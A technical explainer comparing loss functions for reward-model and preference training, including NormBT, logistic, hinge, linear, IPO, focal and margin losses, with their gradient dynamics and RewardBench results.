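The running average $\mu$ accounts for drift in the distances. Hong and colleagues found that both the mean distance and its spread grew over one pass through the data. Their remedy, batch-sum regularization, penalizes nonzero sums of a batch's scores, which restrains this growth but doesn't rebalance individual pairs. When Xie and colleagues removed $\mu$ and divided by the raw distance, average accuracy on RewardBench fell to 67.78%, compared with 72.25% for the ordinary logistic loss. Step size may explain some of that drop.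 They trained with stochastic gradient descent, so if typical distances are well above 1, dividing by them shrinks every step. Adam would have cancelled most of this effect.

Replacing the distance with other similarity measures also did worse than the ordinary loss. Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the hidden states, gave 71.88%, and distances between hidden states averaged over all tokens gave 69.68%. This fits the derivation, because the head takes only the last token's hidden state as input.

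### Accuracy on RewardBench

The main experiments use the two models above and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Unified-Feedback combines many open datasets, and the Skywork set is narrower and more carefully curated. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 256. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the ordinary logistic loss, so NormBT was compared with a tuned baseline. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the four combinations.

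| Model and data | Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | Logistic | 72.25 | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 |
| | NormBT | 73.57 | 95.81 | 39.80 | 77.97 | 80.71 |
| Gemma, Skywork | Logistic | 78.63 | 81.28 | 73.36 | 82.43 | 77.46 |
| | NormBT | 80.12 | 83.80 | 73.46 | 82.50 | 80.71 |
| Llama, Skywork | Logistic | 80.31 | 86.03 | 78.29 | 89.86 | 67.05 |
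| | NormBT | 81.48 | 83.80 | 78.73 | 88.78 | 74.60 |

NormBT also did better in the fourth combination, Llama with Unified-Feedback. The size of that gain is uncertain by about half a point, because the printed average for the logistic loss is 75.24 but the average of its four category scores is 74.70.

Most of the improvement is in reasoning. With Gemma and Unified-Feedback, the changes in the other three categories almost exactly cancel out. With Llama and Skywork, reasoning gained 7.55 points while chat lost 2.23 and safety lost 1.08. The average gains of 1.2 to 1.5 points are small compared with the effect of changing the data. Switching Gemma from Unified-Feedback to Skywork raised the logistic average by 6.4 points.

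Another test used 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and five random seeds for each loss. The average score rose by 1.46 ± 0.61 points and the reasoning score by 5.16 ± 2.13, while any change in safety was within the error. The reasoning gain is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Xie and colleagues compared the two reward models on pairs where exactly one of them was right. NormBT's advantage was clearest among close pairs, as the theory predicts. At medium and large distances, NormBT still helped somewhat after training on Unified-Feedback, but the two losses performed about equally after training on Skywork.

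### Comparisons with other methods

Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with several other changes to training, again with Gemma and Unified-Feedback. Two of these changes use the difference between the responses' ratings, one as a required margin inside the loss and the other as a multiplier on the loss. Label smoothing treats every label as having a 10% chance of being wrong, which lowers each logistic weight by 0.1. Gradient clipping shortens the whole batch's gradient when its length exceeds a limit. The last two columns show the results of adding NormBT to each method.

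| Method | Average | Reasoning | Average with NormBT | Reasoning with NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 72.25 | 75.41 | 73.57 | 80.71 |
| Rating difference as margin | 71.23 | 72.98 | 72.30 | 77.02 |
| Rating difference as multiplier | 72.53 | 78.09 | 73.36 | 80.83 |
| Label smoothing | 69.95 | 72.28 | 73.46 | 80.96 |
| Gradient clipping at 5.0 | 72.69 | 77.96 | – | – |

NormBT improved every loss it was added to, label smoothing most of all. This consistency is more persuasive than any single row, because differences of two or three points in reasoning could be chance, given the spread across seeds. For example, clipping with a limit of 5.0 apparently achieved about half of NormBT's reasoning gain, even though clipping leaves the proportions within a batch unchanged. A limit of 3.0 lowered reasoning to 73.22, but one version of the paper lists the same five figures for a different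 method, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

Xie and colleagues also tested best-of-N selection on 1,000 held-out prompts, with N from 1 to 402, and scored the selected responses with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Responses selected with NormBT scored higher than those selected with the ordinary logistic loss, the two margin variants or label smoothing, and adding NormBT to each variant raised its scores. The gold model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so any errors in that dataset's labels could affect both it and the reward models being tested. They did not use the NormBT reward models to train a policy with reinforcement learning, where small errors in the scores could matter more.

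### Is the effect of distance a bias?

The influence of distance has a good statistical justification, although Xie and colleagues call it a bias. In the Fisher information that Shen and colleagues use, each pair contributes in proportion to the square of its distance, so a label on a far pair provides more information about the head's weights than a label on a close pair with the same score gap. If the hidden states are fixed and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the unweighted logistic loss gives the most precise estimates of those weights from a large dataset, and dividing by distance can only reduce precision. If NormBT helps, it must be because real training departs from these conditions. The hidden states change as the model learns, and a single pass through the data may end before the close pairs have had much effect.

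To test the opposite policy, Xie and colleagues adapted Shen and colleagues' determinant score into a weight that favours far pairs. Safety improved from 77.97 to 78.99, but reasoning fell from 75.41 to 72.90, leaving the average almost unchanged at 72.30. Shen and colleagues' proposal is about which pairs to send to annotators, so this experiment doesn't quite test it, since a pair can be well worth labelling without deserving extra weight in training.

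Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also question the determinant criterion for choosing pairs. They argue that it uses labels to estimate the weights precisely, although the aim is to rank each pair correctly. If a gap's size is very uncertain but the gap is almost certainly positive, another label on that pair does little to improve the ranking. They instead divide the uncertainty about each gap by the gap's size and try to shrink the largest ratio. Doubling the difference between two hidden states doubles both the uncertainty and the gap, so the ratio stays the same. The difference still affects how much information each label provides, because their information matrix contains the same squared differences as Shen and colleagues'. Their theory assumes that no pair is exactly tied.

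Ties and wrong labels are the most serious worry about NormBT. A pair may be close because the model hasn't learned an important difference between the responses, or because there isn't one. Zhao warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that labels may become noisy when responses are too similar. NormBT can't distinguish the two cases, so it gives a mislabelled pair at a tenth of the average distance about ten times the usual loss weight. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but they mostly avoided it by removing pairs with identical ratings and using largely curated labels. A developer using raw user comparisons would have less protection.

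Distance in the last layer isn't a reliable way to find ties, either. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains reward models for generated video, reports that the Bradley-Terry loss often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps. Those pairs can't be close in the last layer if the head's weight vector has a length near 1. The paper labels ties explicitly and adds a tie probability to the model, which brings the gaps for tied pairs back towards zero.

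No independent replication of NormBT seems to have appeared by December 2026, and Xie and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters. Other papers approach the unequal value of pairs differently. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the data used to train Bradley-Terry reward models on mixed and noisy preferences. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) ranks pairs by gradient length as one of its data selection baselines, but it trains policies on reasoning problems, so it doesn't test the reward model result.

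### What changing the loss leaves alone

Replacing the logistic loss changes the gradient weight at a given gap, but not the distance at that step. The earlier batch had gaps of −4, −1, 0, 2 and 6. Suppose the head has length 1 and the distances are 5, 3, 1, 4 and 8, which are invented but large enough to allow those gaps. The length of each pair's gradient in the head is its weight times its distance, and the table shows each pair's share of the total length.

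| Loss | Δ = −4 | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 61% | 27% | 6% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Hinge (m = 1) | 56% | 33% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear | 24% | 14% | 5% | 19% | 38% |
| Sigmoid | 6% | 43% | 18% | 31% | 1% |

The tied pair had 21% of the gradient weight under the logistic loss, but it has only 6% of the total gradient length because its distance is short. The linear loss gives all five pairs equal weight, so the pair the model already ranks best has the longest gradient, because a gap of 6 requires a large distance. Saturation normally hides this effect by giving such pairs almost no weight. Dividing by distance would restore the original gradient shares in the head for any of these losses, although Xie and colleagues tried it only with the logistic loss and its variants.

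## How the dominant pairs change as training proceeds

Every update changes the score gaps, which changes the gradient weights and so each pair's share of the gradient in the next batch. Losses that give pairs similar shares at one step can produce very different models after a few thousand steps.

### One pair over time

Suppose a pair starts at a gap of 0 and no other pair affects it. Its gap grows at a rate equal to its gradient weight, where time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. This is the earlier formula for the change in $\Delta$, with a representation distance of 1 and very small steps. For the logistic loss,

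$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta+e^{\Delta}=t+1$$

Once $t$ is large, $e^{\Delta}$ is much larger than $\Delta$, so the gap is close to $\log t$. The table gives the gaps for six losses, with $m=1$ for the hinge loss.

| Loss | $t=1$ | $t=10$ | $t=100$ | $t=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Exponential | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
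| Sigmoid | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Squared | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1000 |

The first three losses all have exponential tails, so they end up at nearly the same gap, and each further increase of 2.3 in the gap takes about ten times as long as the last. They differ much more for a pair that starts badly misranked. From a gap of −4, the pair reaches a tie after 4 units of time under the linear loss, 5 under the logistic loss, and 63 under the sigmoid loss.

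The earlier batch had gaps of −4, −1, 0, 2 and 6. If each pair could move independently, after 100 units under the logistic loss the gaps would be 4.5, 4.6, 4.6, 4.7 and 6.2. The first pair's gradient share would fall from 42% to 25%, and the share of the pair that started at 2 would rise from 5% to 22%. Saturation by itself evens out the shares because the pairs that are behind catch up.

### Pairs that share weights

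All the pairs in a real reward model train the same parameters, so a change that widens the reward gap for one pair may narrow it for another. For example, a reward head might have two weights, one for length and one for correctness, both starting at 0. In nine pairs out of ten, the chosen response is 2 units longer and 1 unit more correct than the rejected one, a difference of $(2,1)$. In the tenth, the chosen response is 1 unit shorter but 1 unit more correct, a difference of $(-1,1)$.

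Under the logistic loss, every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, so the nine usual pairs together outweigh the exception. The length weight grows quickly and the exception becomes misranked. Because the usual pairs soon saturate while the exception doesn't, the exception's share of the total gradient weight rises from 10% at the start to about a third at $t=2$. It passes half by $t=6.5$, roughly when the model first ranks the exception correctly, and approaches two thirds in the long run. At two thirds, the exception's downward effect on the length weight exactly cancels the upward effect of the nine usual pairs, and only the correctness weight keeps growing.

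Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general result. As before, $x_i$ is the difference between the two hidden states in pair $i$. Suppose that the hidden states are fixed and that some head ranks every pair correctly, which makes the data separable. Then gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a small enough learning rate, gives

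$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector with $\hat w\cdot x_i\ge 1$ for every pair, and $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The direction of $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin direction, the one in which a head of fixed length makes the smallest gap as large as possible. It is also the solution that a support vector machine finds. The theorem covers heads with no constant term, which suits reward models, since the constant $b$ cancels from every gap.

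This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Late in training each weight is close to $e^{-\Delta}$, so a pair with a gap of 3 has 2.7 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 4. If the norm of $w$ doubles, the gaps become 6 and 8, and the ratio rises to 7.4. As $w$ grows, the pairs with the smallest gaps supply nearly all of the gradient, and $w$ ends up as a combination of those few pairs. In the example, $\hat w$ is $(0,1)$, which ignores length.

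The convergence is very slow. At $t=1000$ the length weight in the example is still about a sixth of the correctness weight. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like $1/\log t$, although the loss falls like $1/t$. They also note that the limit doesn't depend on the starting point or on the shape of the loss away from its tail, so the exponential and focal losses lead to the same direction as the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss has the right tail, but the theorem also requires that the weight not vanish at large negative gaps. The sigmoid loss fails this condition, so a run could leave some pairs misranked. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that losses with much heavier tails, which saturate more slowly, don't lead to the maximum-margin direction.

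Training with the hinge loss stops as soon as every gap reaches $m$. In general, it needs a penalty on the length of $w$ to find the maximum-margin boundary, although Tang and colleagues describe the hinge loss as finding that boundary. Without the penalty, the final direction can depend on where training started. In the two-weight example, training with the hinge loss happens to reach $(0,1)$, at about $t=6.7$.

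The direction that training converges to depends on the optimizer. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam ranked all the training data correctly but hadn't reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes. Developers usually train reward models with Adam or AdamW, so that exact limit probably doesn't carry over. Gradient weight still shifts towards the comparisons with the smallest reward gaps, because that shift comes from the loss.

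### Why the linear loss keeps averaging

The linear loss gives every pair a weight of 1 at every gap, so training never shifts weight from one pair to another. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, work out where this leads for a linear model. With fixed hidden states, $N$ pairs and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the length of $w$, the quantity to minimize is

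$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w\cdot x_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The gradient with respect to $w$ is $-\bar x+\lambda w$, where $\bar x$ is the average of the differences $x_i$. Setting it to zero gives

$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\bar x=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\bar h_c-\bar h_r\right)$$

The head is the average chosen hidden state minus the average rejected one, up to scale. A new response scores highly if it resembles the chosen responses more than the rejected ones. Each of the $N$ pairs has weight $1/N$ in the average, however well the model already ranks it.

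In the two-weight example, the average is $(1.7,1)$, so the exception has a gap of $-0.7/\lambda$. The linear loss therefore misranks it at any penalty strength and after any amount of training. It would rank the exception correctly only if more than a third of all pairs were like it. The logistic loss eventually ranks the exception correctly even if it is one pair in a thousand, because the pair's weight in the gradient stays high until the model does so. This helps when the label is right, but it also makes the model fit wrong labels.

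The penalty is necessary because the linear loss has no minimum. Doubling $w$ doubles every gap, so if the average gap is positive, the loss can fall without limit. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ affects only the size of the scores, not their signs, so its value hardly matters for ranking. Early stopping also affects only the size, since $T$ steps from zero at learning rate $\eta$ give $w=\eta T\bar x$, which is the same direction with $\eta T$ in place of $1/\lambda$. Capping each gap at $m$ before computing the loss also changes which pairs contribute. Pairs beyond the cap have no gradient, so the linear loss becomes the hinge loss. Clipping the gradient instead wouldn't help, because it only shortens the steps.

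Without such a limit, the damage can be worse for a policy than for a reward model. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces SPIN, which trains a language model to distinguish human-written responses from those of its own previous version. The scores are log-probability ratios, as in DPO. The most direct objective would be a linear loss on the gap between the two responses' scores, but according to the paper, continued training would then drive the model-written response's score to minus infinity. A probability can't exceed 1 but can get arbitrarily close to 0, so most of the possible widening comes from lowering the model-written response's probability. SPIN instead uses the logistic loss because it is smooth, never falls below zero and has an exponentially decaying tail. The tail slows the gap's growth to roughly $\log t$ but doesn't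 bound it.

A strong penalty makes other losses behave like the linear one. Let $R$ be the length of the longest $x_i$. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that when $\lambda\ge R^2$, the hinge loss with $m=1$ has the same solution as the linear loss. That solution has length at most $R/\lambda$, so no gap can exceed $R^2/\lambda\le 1$, and no pair passes the margin where the hinge's gradient becomes zero. They also prove that for smooth convex losses such as the logistic, the direction of the solution approaches that of $\bar x$ as the penalty grows. Saturation can therefore change which pairs dominate only if the penalty is weak enough to let the gaps grow.

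### When the labels never disagree

The logistic loss has no finite minimum on separable data either. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, turn this into an argument against DPO. If everyone prefers response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model has to give A a probability of 1, which requires an infinite score gap. RLHF normally includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, and the best policy under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

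$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With an infinite gap, B's probability is 0 for any $\beta$. The penalty then has no effect.

People are rarely unanimous, but preference datasets often make them appear so. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. A single label always records a 100% preference for one response, and even with three labels there is a 51% chance that all of them favour A. Most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, so a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would push every reward gap towards infinity.

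Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO score gap is $\beta$ times the difference between the two logarithms, so IPO's target is a score gap of ½, and training pushes any larger gap back down. With two responses, a reference model that gives each a probability of 50%, and unanimous labels, DPO moves the preferred response to 100% whatever $\beta$ is. IPO moves it to $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, which is 62% at $\beta=1$ and 99% at $\beta=0.1$, so the penalty again limits how far the trained model moves from the reference model.

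Azar et al. trained small policies over three possible responses for 18,000 steps. When one response beat both of the others, DPO moved all the probability to it at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when $\beta$ was large. They expect the opposite failure to be more common in real data, where a response appears once and loses, and DPO pushes its probability to zero because of that one comparison.

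These examples have a separate adjustable number for each response, which is the worst case. Tang and colleagues reply that preferences over responses are almost never deterministic in practice, and that losses such as the logistic are then reasonably well behaved. The disagreement depends largely on whether the model can fit individual labels. If it has to score similar pairs similarly, conflicting labels on those pairs keep the gap finite, but this limit disappears if it can memorize each pair.

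Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think reward models are less prone to overfitting than DPO. The ideal scores for unanimous labels are infinite, but developers regularize reward models, which keeps the scores finite. They think this underfitting is crucial for keeping the final policy close to the reference policy. Their argument therefore gives less reason to replace the logistic loss in a reward model than in DPO.

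A finite target also changes which pairs count at the end of training. With fixed features, the squared loss is ordinary linear regression with the same target for every pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives the solution for IPO as

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\mathbf 1$$

where each row of $X$ is one pair's feature difference and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The factor $X^\top\mathbf 1$ is the sum of the differences, just as in the linear loss. The inverse matrix then corrects for directions that many pairs share. In the two-weight example this correction removes the length weight entirely and gives the direction $(0,1)$, where the usual pairs and the exception all have the same gap.

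The target limits the gaps only for pairs in the training data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that DPO and IPO did significantly worse on a common-sense benchmark and two mathematics benchmarks after training on unrelated preference data.

### Gradient starvation

Saturation can also stop a model from learning a useful feature. Suppose the chosen response is 3 units longer in every training pair, and in a fifth of the pairs it is also 1 unit more correct. The feature differences are $(3,0)$ and $(3,1)$. Length ranks every pair correctly, so under the logistic loss every pair's gradient weight soon falls towards zero, including for the pairs that differ in correctness. At $t=100$ the model's coefficient on correctness is 0.14. Without the difference in length, it would be 2.9. If two new responses have the same length and one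 is a unit more correct, the model trained with the length difference gives the better one a probability of little more than 50%, while the model trained without it gives 95%.

The linear loss gives a correctness weight of 20 in both cases, because the length feature can't reduce any pair's weight. Learning about length therefore doesn't slow down learning about correctness, but the length bias remains, since the length weight reaches 300.

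*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a setting where every example of a class has one feature but only some have a second. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under the logistic loss when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. The proof assumes a small penalty on the weights and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly.

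The experiments used images. One task was to classify handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9). The digits' colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A model trained the ordinary way reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 73.0% for a model trained without colour. Noise in the training labels makes this evidence less clear. Digit shape could predict at most 75% of those labels, while colour predicted about 85%, so a model that had learned both features perfectly would still have followed colour whenever they disagreed.

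The second task is more convincing. The network had to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Hair colour is visible, but blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set, so gender was an easy partial substitute. Overall accuracy was 94.6%, but accuracy on blond men, the worst-classified group, was only 40.4%. Adding a penalty on the squared distance between the network's output and a target value, tuned separately for each hair colour, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%.

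The paper's basic version of the penalty has a target of zero. For a reward model, the corresponding output is the score gap, so the penalized loss would be $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$. With $\lambda=0.1$, its gradient weight reaches zero at a gap of about 1.6 and is negative beyond that. This is much like IPO's squared loss, though derived differently. Both losses encourage the model to learn other features only if some pairs go against the easy one. If longer responses win in every pair, the model can give all the pairs the same gap with a correctness weight of zero, so it can meet a finite target without learning anything else. If some shorter responses win, the model can't bring all the gaps to the target using length alone.

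Starvation isn't always harmful. If the easy feature is as reliable on new data as on the training data, ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting. Length isn't that reliable for reward models, because a policy can write longer answers without making them better.

No published work seems to test gradient starvation in a reward model. The closest evidence is in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias in RLHF that plots how the reward model's judgement of each training pair changes during training. In WebGPT, the dataset with the strongest length bias, the judgements varied least and were spread evenly between right and wrong. *A Long Way to Go* presents this as support for the idea that length bias arises when a model can't learn clear features from most of its data. Starvation is nearly the reverse, because the model ranks most pairs confidently and has little gradient left.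 Hard-to-learn data doesn't always lead to length bias. The paper's harmlessness reward model was right on only 68% of held-out pairs, but its scores had a slightly negative correlation with length.

A direct test would vary how often the longer response wins while keeping the rest of the dataset the same, then measure accuracy on pairs of equal length. If starvation matters, that accuracy should fall as length becomes more predictive, and fall more under the logistic loss than under the linear loss.

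### One or two passes through the data

The theorems about separable data describe what happens after very long training. Soudry and colleagues illustrate them with an image classifier trained for 4,000 passes through its data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its held-out loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the weights kept growing and the classifier gave its remaining wrong answers higher probabilities. A reward model usually gets only one or two passes, and Liu and colleagues' run had only about 1,280 steps, so a reward model is unlikely to get close to its maximum-margin direction.

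In a single pass, the model sees each pair once, so a pair's weight depends on how well the model ranks it after learning from other pairs. A small weight means the model has already learned what it needs from earlier pairs to rank this one. In a second pass, the weight may be small only because the model has memorized the pair. Memorized mislabeled pairs then have little effect on training, but so do hard, correct pairs that the model has memorized without learning the general rule.

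The order of the data therefore matters in a short run. Pairs that arrive while all the gaps are near zero have logistic weights close to 0.5, including easy pairs that would have almost no weight later. During this early phase the logistic loss is close to half the linear loss, and the head moves towards the average difference $\bar x$. Tang and colleagues make the approximation more precise by adding the next term:

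$$L(\Delta)\approx L(0)+L'(0)\,\Delta+\tfrac12 L''(0)\,\Delta^2$$

The logistic loss has slope −½ and curvature ¼ at zero, so to second order around zero it behaves like a squared loss with a target gap of 2. The squared loss in the earlier table has a target of 1. The approximation fails for the hinge loss, which has no curvature at zero and a sharp corner at $m$.

How long this phase lasts depends partly on the scale of the initial scores. Under the logistic loss, a pair at a gap of $-s$ has $e^s$ times the weight of a pair at $+s$. If the randomly initialized head produces gaps of around 0.3 in either direction, that ratio is only 1.35. If it produces gaps of around 3, the ratio is 20, and the first updates are driven mostly by pairs that the random head misranked, even though those pairs are no more informative than the others. DPO avoids this problem when the policy starts as a copy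 of the reference model, because every score gap is then zero. A developer can get the same start in a reward model by setting the head's weights to zero.

The early phase, when most gaps are well below 1, ends sooner if the learning rate is higher, the distances between representations are larger, the hidden states grow during training, or a temperature multiplies the gaps before the loss. If a run ends during this phase, the logistic, linear and hinge losses will have produced nearly the same ranking, so comparing them will provide little evidence about saturation.

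## Changing which pairs count with margins, temperatures and focal weights

If a training run is long enough for saturation to matter, a developer can change which pairs dominate without replacing the logistic loss. Small changes to its formula move the gap at which a pair saturates or give some pairs more weight.

### What each adjustment does to the weight

A required margin $m$ goes inside the sigmoid:

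$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \text{weight}=\sigma(m-\Delta)$$

Adding a margin of $m$ moves the ordinary weight curve $m$ units to the right. At a gap of 2, the ordinary weight is 0.12. With $m=3$ it is 0.73, because the pair is still 1 unit short of the margin. Unlike the hinge loss, this loss still has a small, nonzero gradient after the gap passes $m$.

Adding the same margin to every pair makes training concentrate less on hard pairs. A badly misranked pair already has a weight near 1, which can't rise much, while the margin multiplies the weight of a pair far beyond it by nearly $e^m$, or about 20 for $m=3$. In the earlier batch, with gaps of −4, −1, 0, 2 and 6, a margin of 3 lowers the first pair's gradient share from 42% to 27% and raises the fourth pair's from 5% to 20%. With a very large margin, every weight is close to 1 and the loss behaves like the linear loss.

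A factor $c$ outside the logarithm gives the loss $-c\log\sigma(\Delta)$ and the weight $c\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. If $c$ is the same for every pair, Adam cancels it almost completely. If $c$ differs between pairs, the effect is like putting $c$ copies of each pair in the dataset.

A temperature $T$ divides the gap:

$$L=-\log\sigma(\Delta/T),\qquad \text{weight}=\frac{1}{T}\,\sigma(-\Delta/T)$$

A temperature above 1 stretches the loss curve, so pairs saturate at larger gaps. But multiplying the weights of the reward model's head by $T$ restores the original loss. Temperature therefore changes the scale at which the scores start and how fast the head learns, but not which ranking fits the data best. In DPO, $1/\beta$ acts as a temperature, and the policy can't cancel it as easily, because scaling up its scores moves it further from the reference model.

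The focal factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ shrinks the weights of well-ranked pairs. The tempered log, one of the losses that Liu and colleagues tried for their Skywork-Reward models, instead shrinks the weights of misranked pairs. It replaces $-\log p$ with $(1-p^{1-t})/(1-t)$ for some negative $t$, which gives a weight of $p^{1-t}(1-p)$. Setting $t=0$ would give the sigmoid loss, and a negative $t$ reduces the weights of misranked pairs further.

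| Adjustment | Weight at Δ = −4 | Weight at Δ = 0 | Weight at Δ = 2 | Misranked pairs' share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 73% |
| Margin, $m=3$ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Factor, $c=3$ | 2.95 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 73% |
| Temperature, $T=2$ | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 65% |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 1.09 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 86% |
| Tempered log, $t=-1$ | 0.0003 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 19% |

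### Using ratings of how much better a response is

Margins came into reward modeling through data that records how strong each preference is. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta's annotators rated the chosen response as significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better, and Meta gave stronger preferences larger margins. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 (2024) after seeing its benefit shrink as the dataset grew.

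*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison of the two ways to use such ratings. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses and rated the better one as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). Discarding pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much left 6,766 for training. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these pairs with the plain logistic loss, with the rating as a margin, and with the rating as a factor outside the logarithm, which they call scaled Bradley-Terry. They repeated the comparison starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench.

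| Starting point | Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

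The scaled loss gave the highest score from both starting points. The helpfulness model had scored 93.0 before any training on pairs, so only the scaled loss improved on that score.

The gradient weights may explain this. Under the scaled loss, a "much better" pair always has three times the weight of a "slightly better" pair with the same gap. Under the margin loss, the ratio grows with the gap, from almost 1 at a gap of −4 to 1.3 at a tie, 2.7 at a gap of 2 and about 7 at a gap of 6. The ratings therefore have little effect on the margin loss early in training, when the model is still learning to rank the pairs, and the most effect on pairs it already ranks correctly. The margin loss also assumes that one step on the annotators' scale equals one unit of reward, which nothing in the data guarantees.

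In Xie and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, the rating difference also worked slightly better as a multiplier than as a margin. This advantage didn't clearly carry over to policies. Wang and colleagues trained a DPO policy with each of the same three losses, and the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points on each score.

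Margins sometimes help. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, and compares it with Bradley-Terry models on role-playing conversations. Adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry model raised its accuracy on pairs from 70.4% to 71.0%, and from 73.8% to 75.3% when the training data also included general conversations. With the added data, the Bradley-Terry model with a margin beat the basic version of the proposed model, which reached 74.4%.

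### Eight losses on one reward model

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test of loss functions on an actual reward model, using Google's Gemma-2-27B. They trained all eight models on the Skywork dataset, and the table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
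| Logistic with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Squared, with a margin as target | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

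The InternLM2 Technical Report introduces a focal loss with penalty to discourage near-ties. It leaves the logistic loss unchanged for misranked pairs and multiplies it by $(2(1-p))^\gamma$ for correctly ranked pairs. With $\gamma=2$, the weight jumps from 0.5 to 1.19 as a pair passes from just misranked to just correct, then falls to 0.02 at a gap of 2.

The first five losses are within half a point of one another. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. Testing every model on the same pairs cancels part of that error, but the table has only one result per loss, so we can't tell how much a new random seed would change it. The logistic loss may not really be better than the focal loss or the temperature. We would expect a tie for temperature, since training can rescale the head to compensate.

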